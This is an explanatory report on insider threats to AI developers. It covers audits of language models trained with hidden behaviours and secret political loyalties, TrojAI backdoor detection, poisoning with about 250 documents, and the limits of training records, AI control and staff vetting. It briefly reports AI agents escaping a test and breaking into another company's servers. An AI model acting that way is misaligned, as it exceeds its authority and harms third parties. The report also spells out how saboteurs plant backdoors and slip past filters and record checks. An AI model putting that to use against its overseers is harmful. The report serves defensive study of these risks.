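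Games with human teams are small, and nobody can play again after learning the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the teams with an AI agent. They made 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation. Others are narrower, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The agent questioned a model, sometimes with extra tools, and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

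The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which raised this to 58.0%, used a second AI model to write many different openings for the suspect model to continue, outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity were less useful overall. One, meant to make models more honest, reduced the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the models confessed to faults they did not have and the agent followed these false leads.

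The agent's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged across the tools, it found 51.3% of the behaviours in the easiest group of models but 22.2% in the hardest. For the hardest group, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than about two percentage points. A competent saboteur would presumably try to produce a model like those in the hardest group.

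These rates may not hold in real audits. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models could be unusually easy to audit, because brief retraining for one behaviour tends to leave clear traces. But the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is not Anthropic's most capable model, and they expect better use of the tools would improve its results.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a method that worked on all seven AuditBench models in its experiment. The researchers chose these seven from 13 because they showed their hidden behaviour in more than half of the relevant tests and much more often than an ordinary model did. That is reasonable for testing whether a method works at all, but the six excluded models, whose behaviour was weaker or less distinctive, may better represent what a careful saboteur would leave behind.

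### A loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger tested a loyalty closer to what a politically motivated insider might want. They trained models of three sizes to encourage harmful actions that would benefit a particular politician, but only if the user already held extreme views that favored such actions. Otherwise the models behaved like ordinary assistants. When the conditions were met, the models showed the loyalty about 70% of the time. When the researchers substituted a different politician, the rate was at most 1%.

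The researchers then questioned the models in five ways, including asking them directly and writing the start of their answers for them. They also varied how much the auditor knew.

| What the auditor knew | Highest detection rate for any method and model |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The circumstances that activate this loyalty | 0% |
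| The politician it serves, but not the circumstances | 17% |

An automated auditing program did no better when it did not know the politician. Knowing both the politician and the circumstances helped, but an auditor with such a specific suspicion can find evidence for it even in a model that has not been trained to be loyal. The smallest model produced apparently loyal answers in 70% of these audits before the researchers had given it that training.

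The experiment tested only auditors who could question a model but not look inside it, and its largest model had 32 billion parameters, which is small for a frontier developer. The result is still a serious warning for customers and outside assessors who can only chat with a model.

Reading the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate 100 randomly chosen conversations from each training set by how worrying they were. The model identified planted examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though it raised more false alarms as the share fell. An auditor may therefore learn more from the training records than from the finished model, if the records are complete.

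### The TrojAI programme

The experiments so far involved a few dozen models at most. TrojAI, which the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA ran from 2020, was a much larger programme. It paid several teams to write software to examine a model and estimate the chance that it contained a backdoor, or "trojan". Its results appear in the final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues.

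The programme's evaluators prepared 19,264 models, from small image classifiers to language models with up to nine billion parameters. About half had trojans. The evaluators ran the teams' software on models the teams had never seen. Many of these were clean, so TrojAI could also count false alarms, which AuditBench could not do because all its models had a hidden behaviour.

One successful approach looked for statistical oddities in the weights. It was fast and worked well on small models when a team had similar clean and trojaned models for comparison, but it was much less effective on large ones. Another approach worked backwards from the model to the trigger. This needed far more computing power but scaled better to larger models.

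In a 2024 round on language models, the best detectors from four teams separated clean and trojaned models perfectly. But the test set had only 12 models, and every trojan in it worked at least 95% of the time. When evaluators tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable trojans, some did much worse, and the worst was little better than guessing. An unreliable trojan can still be useful to an attacker who can try it repeatedly. In an earlier round on models that answer questions, less reliable trojans had hardly affected the detectors, so results in one setting don't reliably predict results in another.

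Detectors also flagged clean models. A model that has seen cows only on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit such a mistake much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these mistakes "natural trojans". They make it harder to infer intent from a model, because a tester who finds a dangerous weakness still has to establish whether anyone planted it.

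The report calls large language models a "security crisis" because they have too many possible inputs and too many subtle kinds of trigger for the older methods to handle. Even after finding a trojan, nobody yet knows how to remove it with certainty without damaging the rest of the model.

### How little poisoned data is enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned documents to plant a backdoor in a large model as in a small one. People had assumed that the attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to attack because they learn from more data. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models with between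 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training set to teach the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase.

At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, but 100 were not. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect them.

Producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour, so the experiment does not show that 250 documents could give a model a subtle loyalty. In a related test, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch languages. Frontier models also have many more than 13 billion parameters, so applying the finding to them is an extrapolation.

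Checking samples of the data is not enough, because poisoned documents can be very rare. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. If the other documents were about as long, roughly one in 620,000 was poisoned, and a reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have less than a 2% chance of seeing one. The monitor in Lamerton and Roger's experiment had an easier task, because even its most diluted sample of 100 conversations would contain about three planted ones on average.

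A developer can use software to filter all of a model's training text, but the filter has to be extremely accurate. Banerjee and Aarne consider a hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). They calculate that even if a filter caught 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker could overcome it with poison amounting to only 0.00029% of the total. If the filter also rejected 1% of harmless text, the developer would lose a trillion tokens of good data. They also cite an experiment in which poisoned examples passed a filter that had a full description of the attack.

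Insiders have an advantage in the later stages of training, when developers mostly use private data. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies check this data less carefully than text from the web. But outsiders can poison public text, so finding poisoned data does not prove an insider was involved. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator used public code repositories to plant a backdoor in the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 that let users bypass its safeguards.

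They treat this as evidence that attacks are already happening. Reese and colleagues are more cautious and describe most public cases as academic demonstrations or fairly simple attempts. They found no coordinated attacks when they ran TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories, but this is only modest evidence that there were none, given how those detectors performed elsewhere.

### What a clean result is worth

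In most of these experiments, the auditors knew that someone had planted something. They could keep looking until they found it or ran out of time, and the organisers could tell them whether they were right. A company that examines its own model does not know whether there is anything to find. If it finds nothing, the model may be clean, or the auditors may not have tried the right prompt. If a trigger would turn up in one ordinary prompt in ten million, a million random prompts would miss it about 90% of the time.

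The value of a test also depends on how common tampering is, which nobody knows. Banerjee and Aarne make reasonable judgments about who is likely to attempt it, but these do not provide a base rate. They consider states the most likely to try. They consider insiders moderately likely, because legitimate access makes success easier but the threat of prosecution deters some people. This group includes executives, who can often override security controls. They are less worried about ordinary criminals, who can make more money from theft or ransom.

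Suppose, for illustration, that one model in a hundred has a planted flaw and that a test wrongly flags 5% of clean models.

| Share of planted flaws that the test finds | Chance that a model is compromised if it passes | Chance that a model is compromised if the test flags it |
|---|---|---|
| 22.2% | 0.82% | 4.3% |
| 35.5% | 0.68% | 6.7% |
| 58.0% | 0.44% | 10.5% |
| 95% | 0.05% | 16.1% |

The first three detection rates come from AuditBench, although its agent had to name a behaviour rather than decide whether one existed. At those rates, passing the test lowers the risk from 1% to between 0.4% and 0.8%. That is some reassurance, but not much if the model will write software for banks or armies. Even if the test finds 95% of planted flaws, a flagged model is still probably clean, so a company that dismissed the engineer responsible for every flagged model would mostly dismiss innocent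 people.

The figures also depend on the saboteur knowing nothing about the test. An insider may be able to run the company's tests before the auditors do, and hold back any model that fails. The company can reduce this advantage by keeping some tests secret from the people who train the model, but it then has to trust someone else with those tests.

### Checking how the developer made the model

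Since testing a finished model reveals so little, Banerjee and Aarne recommend also checking the process that produced it. They want developers to record the source and date of each item of training data, which model wrote any synthetic text, and how the data was later filtered or altered. Developers would keep the data in storage that nobody can overwrite and require several people to approve changes. If someone found a backdoor, investigators could trace it to particular documents and perhaps to the person who added them.

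Another safeguard is a signed record of the model. The developer calculates a hash, a short code that changes if even one number in the file changes, and signs it electronically. Anyone who later compares the running model with that hash can see whether someone has replaced it. This works well after training ends, but during training the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed version to compare with. Banerjee and Aarne suggest saving snapshots throughout training, together with the data and settings for each step, but concede that storing all this would be a major problem.

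With such records, an independent party could repeat parts of the training and check that the results match. Repeating a run generally does not give exactly the same result at present, so a mismatch does not prove tampering. Banerjee and Aarne therefore call for research on making training exactly repeatable. If it were, repeating a randomly chosen tenth of the steps would have a 10% chance of catching a single altered step and about an 88% chance of catching at least one of 20. This would take roughly a tenth of the computation needed to repeat the whole run.

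Goldwasser and colleagues found that repeating a training run exactly does not rule out a backdoor. A dishonest trainer who chooses the random numbers used in training can plant one while otherwise following the agreed procedure on the agreed data, and repeating the run with the same numbers would reproduce it. They suggest that the verifier could supply the numbers, that the trainer could prove it had drawn them fairly, or that several servers could generate them together, which works if at least one server is honest.

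They also point out that such checks work best when the customer has specified the training and only needs someone else's computers. A customer who relies on the developer's expertise, as nearly everyone who uses a frontier model does, has no agreed procedure to check the work against.

### When the record-keeper is the culprit

All these checks rely on records, and somebody has to keep them. If that person is the saboteur, each check has a gap.

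| Check | What it can establish | What a dishonest record-keeper could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Log of training data | Where the listed data came from | Omit harmful items or describe them as harmless |
| Signed model | Nobody has changed the model since the signing | Sign a model that is already compromised |
| Repeated training | The recorded data and settings produce this model | List harmful data as ordinary data, so that the result matches |
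| Known bad samples planted to test a data filter | The filter catches those samples | Make sure that it catches them but lets other bad data through |

The checks are stronger together. A saboteur who leaves harmful data out of the log risks discovery when someone repeats the training from the log and gets a different model. To avoid this, the saboteur has to keep the data in the log, where an auditor can read it. The auditor may still overlook one document in 620,000, but investigators could find it later if the model misbehaved.

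This works only if different people control the checks. An administrator who keeps the log, holds the signing key and organises the repeat run can make a false record pass all three checks. Even if nobody can alter the log afterwards, the administrator can still make a false entry in the first place, but would have to plan the deception in advance.

Banerjee and Aarne also propose dividing work on the data filters among separate teams, so that no ordinary employee understands the whole system well enough to evade it. They acknowledge that this slows the work and gives more power to the few people who see everything. A company that adopts the idea therefore needs to watch those people most closely.

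Under the remaining defence, known as AI control, users give the model narrow tasks, isolate it from important systems and monitor what it does, so nobody has to establish that the model is clean. Banerjee and Aarne add that a government could buy models from several developers and have the models check each other's work, since a saboteur at one company is unlikely to control the others. A second model has a fair chance of spotting a security flaw in code. It would be much less likely to notice advice that leans slightly towards one politician or country, because each answer might look reasonable on its own.

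## The anthrax letters and the limits of screening people

Checks on a finished model and its records work only if at least some of the people running the checks are honest. An employer might try to ensure this by screening people before trusting them. Governments have long screened staff who handle state secrets, nuclear material or dangerous germs, and they have published far more about the results than AI companies have.

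The best-documented case of a suspected insider in dual-use science is Bruce Ivins, a US Army researcher who worked on anthrax vaccines. The FBI concluded that he sent the 2001 anthrax letters.

### The case against Ivins

In September and October 2001, someone mailed at least five letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The letters threatened America in the name of Islam. In the early years, investigators could not tell whether a foreign state, a terrorist group or one person had sent them.

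The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) describes how investigators settled on Ivins. In 2007, they concluded that the spores descended from a batch he had made and kept at the Army's biodefence institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. They then ruled out everyone else who could have had access to it. Ivins had worked alone in the laboratory late at night just before each mailing, which was unusual for him, and he gave no convincing reason. Investigators believed he wanted to save the vaccine programme to which he had devoted his career. The programme had been failing before the attacks and recovered after them. Prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment in July 2008 when he took an overdose and died.

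No court ever tested this evidence. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found that the spores in the letters were consistent with Ivins's batch, but that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where they came from. It also found the link weaker than the Justice Department had claimed. The review did not assess the rest of the investigation and took no position on Ivins's guilt. Several members of Congress, including Senator Patrick Leahy, who had been sent one of the letters, doubted that Ivins was solely responsible. Any lesson about screening therefore depends on Ivins's guilt, which many experts accept but nobody has proved in court.

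If the FBI was right, Ivins's job helped conceal what he had done. He was supposed to grow anthrax, so it was unremarkable that he had it. He was also one of the experts who helped the investigators, and in March 2002 he attended a meeting where a supervisor explained what she was seeing in the mailed material.

The investigation also shows how easily an innocent colleague can look guilty. In August 2002, the public learned that the FBI was interested in Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the same institute. He had had access to anthrax there, seemed to know how an attack by post would work, and had filled several prescriptions in 2001 for an antibiotic that treats anthrax. But people in biodefence often wrote scenarios of such attacks for training, and Hatfill had a persistent infection that could explain the antibiotic. Investigators finally excluded him because he had never had access to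 the rooms that held Ivins's batch.

### What the panel found in his records

After Ivins died, a federal judge authorised a panel to study his psychiatric history. Its nine members were psychiatrists, a toxicologist and two officials from the American Red Cross, where Ivins had volunteered. According to CBS News' *Panel*, they found that he already had a long history of mental illness when the Army institute hired him in 1980, and that it would have disqualified him from a secret-level clearance if anyone had known. He had left it off his medical forms. He did name a psychiatrist he had seen about a year before he was hired, but the background investigators neither interviewed her nor read her records.

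The Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* reports that when the attacks occurred, the psychiatrist who had treated Ivins in the 1970s immediately wondered whether he was behind them, although she had not seen him for two decades. He came under suspicion as early as 2004, but the FBI did not question any of his therapists until July 2008.

The Army also did not reinvestigate Ivins at regular intervals. It told CBS News that it did not require periodic reinvestigations until 2009. It also said that it granted him a clearance in September 2004, three years after the letters, but The Bulletin describes a clearance that he needed to start work in 1980. The 2004 clearance may have been a renewal.

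The panel's criticism of the background check is convincing, because an investigator who has the name of an applicant's psychiatrist should call her. Its broader claim that the records should have kept Ivins away from anthrax is harder to assess. The chairman, Gregory Saathoff, had consulted for the FBI during the investigation, and the members knew how the case had ended. A troubled medical history looks more alarming to a reader who already believes the patient became a murderer. To support that claim, the panel would have needed to know how many other scientists had similar histories and never harmed anyone. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012) notes that no member of the panel believed a "bioterrorist profile" exists.

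Experts disagree about what Ivins intended. The panel thought he wanted revenge on imagined enemies and to feel more important. Bunn and Sagan, in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, a study of security failures written for managers of nuclear sites, accept that he probably sent the letters but think he may not have meant to kill or sicken anyone. On their reading, he mainly wanted to revive interest in the anthrax threat, and would have killed many more people if he had been trying to. Both views remain possible even after seven years of investigation, with thousands of emails and decades of medical records to draw on. An employer deciding whether to hire someone has only a small fraction of that material.

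The panel made 14 recommendations, including that employers examine medical records more thoroughly, that clearances require consent to release those records, and that background investigators learn to recognise signs of mental illness (The Washington Times, 2011). These measures might have caught Ivins, but they might also discourage employees from seeing a therapist, which would itself harm security. During a group therapy session in July 2008, Ivins threatened to kill colleagues. *Final Report on Independent Amerithrax Review* (Reynolds, 2011) reports the panel's conclusion that only his involuntary commitment for treatment prevented a mass shooting.

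### The rules that followed

HHS/CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012) tightened the rules for American laboratories by placing the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse in a group called Tier 1. Laboratories that hold these agents must assess employees before giving them access and keep monitoring them afterwards. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* tells laboratories to set up ways for employees to report worrying behaviour in themselves and their colleagues.

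Continued monitoring was the more important change. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) had pointed out that the people accused or convicted in several major American spying and terrorism cases had already passed their screening. The Federal Select Agent Program's guidance gives the example of an impostor who joins a laboratory to steal from it, and a careful check before hiring might expose that person. But the guidance also mentions an honest researcher who gives in to coercion and a legitimate employee who misuses an agent after a major change in their life, and there may have been nothing to find when either was hired.

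It is unclear how well the rules work. The NSABB, a board that advises the US government on biosecurity, observed in 2008 that it is hard to know what such a programme has prevented. A laboratory with no incidents in ten years may have excellent screening or may never have employed anyone dangerous. The NSABB (2009) also warned that an overly burdensome programme could deter responsible scientists from this research, which also produces the vaccines and treatments needed after an attack.

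Monitoring also depends on colleagues who are willing to speak up. Bunn and Sagan describe how the US Army ignored Nidal Hasan, a psychiatrist and major who for years defended suicide bombers in front of peers and supervisors. Removing an officer was slow and troublesome, his specialty was in demand, and some colleagues feared disciplining a Muslim for his opinions would look like discrimination. His performance reviews stayed positive. Two offices of a counterterrorism task force each believed the other was following his emails to an extremist. In November 2009, he shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas.

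After that attack, the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, studied whether such violence could be predicted. *Violent Behavior Cannot Be Reliably Predicted, Panel Says* (Aftergood, 2012) reports that the board found nobody can do so reliably and recommended concentrating on prevention and mitigation. This finding is consistent with the many warnings in Hasan's case, because picking a future killer out of a large population is much harder than following up on one officer who openly praises suicide bombers. Hasan's superiors needed to write honest reviews and read each other's files, which did not require a theory of who becomes violent.

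### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Screening can also mean testing everyone, including people who have given no cause for concern. The US government has done this with the polygraph, or lie detector, which records bodily signs such as heart rate while a person answers questions. An examiner uses these signs to judge whether the answers were truthful, but an honest person who is afraid of being disbelieved can show the same signs as a liar.

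Ivins took a polygraph test in 2002, and the examiner decided that he had passed. Investigators later learned that he had been taking psychiatric medication at the time, and asked two more examiners to review the results. Both saw "classic" signs that he had used tricks to beat the test. The Department of Justice says that not every examiner in 2002 was trained to spot such tricks. That may be true, but Ivins was already a suspect by the time of the review, and an employer who tests thousands of people has to get the right answer before anyone is under suspicion.

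The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) uses a hypothetical example to show why screening people is so hard. In a group of 10,000 government employees, 10 are spies. All of them take a polygraph test that is more accurate than the research gives reason to expect, and the examiners can choose how much evidence of lying they require before failing someone.

| Setting of the test | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail | Share of those failing who are spies |
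|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Avoids false alarms | 2 | 8 | 39 | 4.9% |

With the first setting, security staff have to find eight spies among 1,606 people who failed. The second setting passes nearly all the loyal employees, but also eight of the ten spies. When a trait is this rare, overall accuracy is almost meaningless. The second setting classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but a test that passed everybody would be right 99.9% of the time.

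Real polygraph screening probably performs worse than this. The committee based its accuracy estimates on 57 studies of specific incidents, usually mock crimes. A person who has just pretended to steal something knows whether "no" is a lie, but someone asked whether they have ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person may be unsure. Spies can also prepare. Bunn and Sagan mention that Aldrich Ames, who sold CIA secrets to Moscow, passed his lie detector tests, and that Robert Hanssen, who did the same at the FBI, avoided job moves that would have required him to take one.

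The committee thought that polygraphs might still deter some spies and prompt some confessions even if they are inaccurate, because people believe in them. But managers who also believe in them may relax other precautions. The US Energy Department, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, later cut its screening programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

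### The same arithmetic at an AI company

Suppose an AI company has 3,000 employees, three of them malicious. It uses a test that catches 80% of malicious people and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. These numbers are invented, but the test is better than the polygraph in the National Research Council's example, which also caught 80% of spies but flagged 16% of loyal employees.

On average, the test flags 2.4 malicious employees (80% of 3) and about 150 honest ones (5% of 2,997). If the company dismissed all of the roughly 152 people flagged, more than 98% of them would be honest.

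The company could give everyone on the list a second, equally accurate test. If the results of the two tests are independent, about 1.9 malicious employees and 7.5 honest ones fail both. The share of malicious employees on the list rises to about 20%, but the company misses 36% of all malicious employees because either test can miss them.

| Who is on the list | Malicious employees, out of 3 | Honest employees, out of 2,997 | Share of the list that is malicious |
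|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who fails one test | 2.4 | 150 | 1.6% |
| Everyone who fails both of two independent tests | 1.9 | 7.5 | 20% |
| Everyone who fails both, if honest people who failed the first have a 30% chance of failing the second | 1.9 | 45 | 4% |
| Everyone who fails either of two independent tests | 2.9 | 292 | 1% |

It is generous to assume that the two tests' errors are independent, because an anxious person may fail both a polygraph and a stressful interview, and an accomplished liar may pass both. In the third row, honest people who fail the first test are unusually likely to fail the second, which removes most of the benefit of the second test.

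For half the people flagged by a single test to be guilty, the test could wrongly flag only about one honest employee in 1,250, and no known test of character has a false-positive rate nearly that low.

A weak test can still be useful if the company treats the result as a reason to look more closely. The National Research Council advised agencies to use the polygraph this way, if they used it at all. Investigating 152 people for a week each would keep about three investigators busy for a year, which a large developer could afford. The investigators would need something better than another test of character. They could look for conduct like Ding's at Google, and those checks would work on the other 2,848 employees as well.

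Wrongly flagging someone also does less harm before hiring than after. An employer who rejects 5% of good applicants by mistake loses some talent and treats some people unfairly, but does not ruin anyone's established career. That is a reasonable argument for doing more checks at the start, although a state that wants to place a spy can send several applicants.

### Measuring malevolence

Background checks examine a person's past conduct, but some researchers would prefer to measure personality. In *Reducing Long-Term Risks from Malevolent Actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann discuss people with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic, Machiavellian (manipulative and indifferent to morality) or sadistic traits. Althaus and Baumann are mainly concerned with leaders, because dictators with such traits caused some of the worst catastrophes in history and future ones might control advanced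 AI. They want researchers to develop "manipulation-proof" measures that institutions could use to screen candidates for very powerful positions, such as heads of government and chief executives.

People can fake existing measures. Many are questionnaires, and a deceptive person can tell that agreeing with "I enjoy deceiving others" will count against them. Interviews are harder to fake, but manipulative people are often charming, and interviewers respond to charm. If half of the malicious employees in the earlier example learned to fake the test perfectly, it would miss the better liars, catch only 1.2 malicious employees on average, and still flag 150 honest people.

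Althaus and Baumann therefore suggest looking at measures that are harder to control, such as brain imaging. The polygraph was also supposed to record reactions that people could not control, but the National Research Council found that people can consciously alter every bodily sign it records. The council also considered brain measurements, facial expressions and voice analysis, and found in 2003 that none had outperformed the polygraph. Better methods may have appeared since, but anyone proposing one for hiring should first show that it works on people who are trying to beat it.

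Even a perfect measure of these traits would not measure intent. Many people with unpleasant personalities never commit a crime, and some insiders do serious damage without being cruel or manipulative. Bunn and Sagan give the example of Oleg Savchuk, who allegedly put a virus into the control system of a Lithuanian nuclear plant to show that it needed better security. In Northern Ireland in 2004, criminals kidnapped the families of the two bank managers needed to open a vault and forced the managers to help steal £26 million.

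The proposal is more promising for the leaders Althaus and Baumann have in mind than for ordinary staff. They argue that malevolent people are more likely than others to seek power and to get it, so the base rate may be much higher among candidates for the top job than among engineers. If it were, say, one in 20, about 46% of the flags from a test with the same accuracy as before would be correct, compared with 1.6% for the whole workforce. There would also be few enough candidates to interview their former colleagues at length. But somebody would need the authority to make a chief executive or founder take the test and to act on the result.

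### Screening by nationality

Alfozan, who is awaiting trial, and Ding are both foreign nationals. Cases like theirs lead some people to propose limits on which nationalities a frontier developer may hire. There is a serious security argument for this. Foreign governments can pressure their citizens by threatening relatives at home, withholding passports or appealing to patriotism, so an employee who does not want to spy may still be unable to refuse. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work.

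Bunn and Sagan describe a case where considering group membership would probably have saved a life. In 1984, Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi ordered an attack on Sikh separatists inside Sikhism's holiest site. Officials suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter of her compound, but she refused, saying she could not claim to be secular if she removed people of one community from her own house. Two of the guards killed her that October. But the officials were responding to a specific and recent event, and they proposed moving the guards without dismissing them. A rule against hiring researchers from a large country would be much broader and would not be a response to any such event.

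Nationality is a poor predictor even if one assumes that it matters a great deal. Suppose that 600 of the company's 3,000 employees come from countries whose governments it fears, and that each is five times as likely as a colleague to be malicious. If there are three malicious employees, on average 1.7 of them will be among the 600 and 1.3 among the other 2,400. Excluding the whole group would remove about 598 honest people and leave over 40% of the malicious ones in place. A foreign service that noticed the policy could also recruit Americans. Ames and Hanssen, who did some of the worst damage in the history of US intelligence, were American citizens, and so was Ivins.

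The loss of talent would be severe. In 2022, about as many of the leading AI researchers at American institutions had earned their undergraduate degrees in China as in the United States, according to the think tank MacroPolo. Researchers turned away by American companies would keep working on AI, and some would presumably go home and help the government the policy was meant to frustrate.

The people affected would also have done nothing wrong. In 1999, prosecutors charged Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, with 59 counts of mishandling secret information, after an investigation into suspected spying for China. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. The government then dropped all but one of the charges, and the judge apologised to him. Lee had copied secret files, and Bunn and Sagan list him among insiders who may have behaved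 badly without malice. A case like his gives honest foreign employees a reason not to report contacts from home that a security team would want to know about.

US export rules use nationality in a more limited way. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, so the employer may need a licence. Permanent residents are exempt, so the rule would not have covered Ding or Alfozan.

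Employers can address coercion more directly by requiring all employees, whatever their nationality, to disclose foreign funding and approaches from foreign officials, and by promising to help those who report threats against their families. These measures would not stop a willing spy, but they would give a frightened employee a way to get help.

### Dealing with grievances early

Besides screening for people with harmful intentions, an employer can try to prevent those intentions from forming. The main evidence for this comes from CERT, a cybersecurity centre at Carnegie Mellon University, whose researchers studied insiders who had sabotaged computer systems in critical infrastructure. According to the results Bunn and Sagan cite, 92% of the attacks followed a bad experience at work, such as a dismissal, a demotion or a dispute with the employer. In 97% of cases, supervisors or colleagues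 had already noticed worrying behaviour, but the organisation had ignored it.

The researchers started from known saboteurs and looked backwards, so these figures do not show how many unhappy employees become saboteurs. Colleagues may also remember a person's behaviour as more worrying once they know about the attack. If a fifth of the staff at the company with 3,000 employees had a serious dispute or disappointment in a given year, that would be 600 people, nearly all of them harmless. A grievance is therefore an even worse way to identify malicious employees than the test that flagged 152 people.

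Disgruntlement works much better as a reason to help employees than as a reason to suspect them. Flagging an honest employee as a suspected spy can wreck a career, but settling an honest employee's complaint benefits both the employee and the manager, so the high number of false positives is no longer a serious objection. Bunn and Sagan recommend recognizing good work, dealing with bullying bosses, and having complaint procedures that visibly lead to action. They think these measures are neither difficult nor expensive.

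The intern who disrupted training at ByteDance is a possible example. If his complaints were ignored, as he says, a manager who divided the processors fairly might have prevented the sabotage. But his former colleagues give a different account, and someone who has been caught has good reason to present himself as a victim.

Ivins had grievances too. According to the Department of Justice, in the months before the letters critics were attacking his vaccine, he feared that his programme would close, and he felt abandoned in his personal life. But many scientists lose their funding and feel lonely, and the panel's account of his history suggests that he had problems that began long before his career was in trouble, which a good supervisor or a kinder workplace might not have solved.

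Bunn and Sagan admit that nobody knows how much disgruntlement adds to the risk that an insider will steal nuclear material or sabotage a plant. Nor does anyone know how much it adds to the risk that an insider will steal model weights. *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (2016), by Andrew Moore and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon, argues that employees who feel supported by their employer are less likely to turn against it, but the research was exploratory. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats*, which draws on 35 years of work in defence personnel security, also favours more attention to human factors and acknowledges significant gaps in what researchers know.

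Some motives have little to do with how an employer treats people. Ding wanted to benefit himself and his own company, and better treatment by his manager would not have made Google's secrets less valuable to him. Bunn and Sagan quote the Justice Department's account of Hanssen, which mentions low self-esteem and money, but also a fascination with spying and a conviction that he could get away with it. A higher chance of being caught might have deterred him more than a better complaints procedure.

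Support and surveillance can also undermine each other. Colleagues are usually the first to notice that someone is drinking heavily or has stopped talking to people, but they hesitate to report a friend to a security department. Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008 and told fellow union members to "look out" if a holy war came. The rules required them to report such remarks, but apparently nobody did. Mobley was later arrested in Yemen over alleged links to al-Qaeda. Colleagues would probably report more if their reports usually led to help, and to an investigation only when there were signs of wrongdoing. If employees learn that they can lose their access by asking for counselling, the company will hear about fewer problems.

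### What AI companies disclose about vetting

Frontier developers have published more about their technical controls than about how they vet people. Even Anthropic's admission about sophisticated insiders concerned the strength of its defences, not the reliability of its staff.

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing people close to the company, that OpenAI had tightened its vetting of employees as part of a wider security overhaul prompted by fears of foreign spying. Alfozan joined OpenAI that month. No public information shows whether he went through the stricter checks, or whether any check could have revealed what prosecutors now allege.

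No leading developer appears to publish how many applicants it rejects on security grounds, how many employees it flags, or how many of those turn out to have done something wrong. Such totals would help a spy much less than details of the screening methods would. Delaney and colleagues want regulators to receive the number of flagged employees, but that number would be hard to interpret alone. The test described above would flag about 150 people at a company of 3,000 even if none were malicious. A regulator would also need to know how many of the flagged employees the company investigated, and what it found.

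## The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. They deny this, and Korbak and Balesni say the company dismissed them because of their safety work.

Korbak and Balesni had led a 2025 paper on the "chain of thought", the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. People can read it for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. Both men worried that companies would adopt new model designs whose reasoning nobody could read. Wang coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up, and a petition signed by hundreds of OpenAI employees popularized the term.

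### How the leak inquiry reached them

On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made the model more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused", but within weeks the company was looking for a leaker. The fullest account of what followed is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Hindustan Times reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation.

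According to Balesni, investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who had criticised Anthropic's security standard. Greenblatt had a legitimate reason to talk to OpenAI staff. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, look into the attack, and METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs.

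Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and saw that some had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Greenblatt. A week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation. He says he communicated with Greenblatt on Signal and through OpenAI's messaging system. Balesni had helped write a proposal for companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't see. He says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

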